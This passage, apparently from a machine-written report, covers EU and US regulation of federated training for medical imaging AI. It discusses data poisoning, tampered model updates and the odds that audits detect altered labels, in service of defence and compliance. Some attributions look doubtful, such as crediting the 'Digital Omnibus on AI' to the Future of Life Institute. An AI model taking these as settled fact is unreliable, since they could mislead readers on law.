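No official body has yet specified how much robustness is enough. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. The duties could also shrink for medical devices, because the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes a new rule that lets the European Commission limit them where product safety law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

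The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025, will make it easier for researchers to use health records from other institutions and countries. It is expected to support the training of AI on health data, according to a passage of the AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and Jacquemin reports that a federated model is being tested in it. Researchers will have to work in approved secure environments and may take out only non-personal data. If a model update counts as personal data, a project would have to show that the masked update does not before sending it out each round, or place the coordinator inside the protected system. Most of the rules on research use apply from March 2029.

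### Health privacy and medical devices in the United States

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, lets hospitals share data without patients' permission once nobody can reasonably identify the patients. A hospital can meet this standard by removing 18 kinds of identifiers, such as names and record numbers, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. A model update contains no names, but the first method also requires that the hospital know of no way to identify someone from what remains. Given the attacks described earlier, an expert's determination seems easier to defend, and the expert could use the same attack tests as a European project.

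The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device and judges whether it is safe and effective for its stated purpose. It expects developers to test on data kept separate from the training data. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 lists data poisoning among the threats to AI devices. Under guidance from December 2024, a developer can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance, along with the tests each new version must pass. A federation that wants to continue training after approval could include its site votes, rare-disease tests and rollback rules in that request.

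### Whether developers can vouch for data they cannot see

Article 10 looks hard to satisfy if the developer has never seen any of the training images. *Federated Learning* (2021), a review of medical uses, attributes the method's particular vulnerability to attack partly to the fact that developers don't inspect the data. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* also accepts that developers are less able to explore the data and fix problems.

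The law requires appropriate practices and the best quality possible, but it does not require one person to see all the data, so each hospital can inspect its own images and document the result. As Ellrott and colleagues recommend, the hospitals can also share summaries, such as the number of cases, the makes of scanner and the share of missing values. The amended AI Act also requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. If a hospital's training counts as a service to the developer, this requirement would support a right to audit.

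An independent auditor could check a random sample of images inside each hospital. If 50 of a hospital's 1,000 labels are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If an attacker has altered only ten, the chance is 46%. If the hospital has rewritten its update without touching its images, the audit will find nothing. Developers can therefore give good evidence that the data are free of common mistakes, but much weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with the training.

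Centralized training also has this weakness. A developer who pools 20,000 images can look at all of them and still miss ten that a hospital subtly altered. But the developer controls the training, so participants cannot rewrite updates. The developer can also keep the images as evidence, which makes a later investigation much easier.

### Whether privacy rules hinder the detection of attacks

Privacy law can make attacks harder to detect because it encourages projects to hide updates and keep as little data as possible, while investigators want to compare updates and keep records for years. If a patient withdraws consent and the hospital deletes the scan, an auditor can no longer repeat the training exactly. Jacquemin cites reviewers who think medical research may need both differential privacy and secure multiparty computation, a family of methods that includes secure aggregation. A project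 that followed this advice could not compare individual updates unless it also used one of the slower encrypted filters.

The AI Act's rules on bias create the same difficulty. Developers may use sensitive data, including health data, to detect and correct bias only if other data would not be enough. They may not give other parties access to the sensitive data, and they must delete it after correcting the bias. A university therefore cannot use this rule to collect scans from 20 hospitals and look for a group of patients for whom the model works poorly. Each hospital would have to run the test itself and send only the results.

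The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk but does not prescribe secure aggregation. It also requires personal data to be accurate and protected against unauthorised changes. A project that shows the updates to a trusted coordinator, and justifies this well in its impact assessment, may therefore comply as well as one that hides them. The experiments with site votes show that some detection is possible even when the updates stay hidden. Privacy rules make tracing and evidence-keeping harder, and regulators could help by stating how long a federation may keep updates for security audits. Compliance with privacy law does not show that a model is safe, since a model can leak no records and still misdiagnose one group of patients.

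European and US regulators assess a medical device for the purpose its developer states, so the 20 hospitals will approve the model only for diagnoses with at least 20 independent test cases. The instructions will tell doctors not to rely on the model for any other diagnosis, even when it reports a scan as normal.
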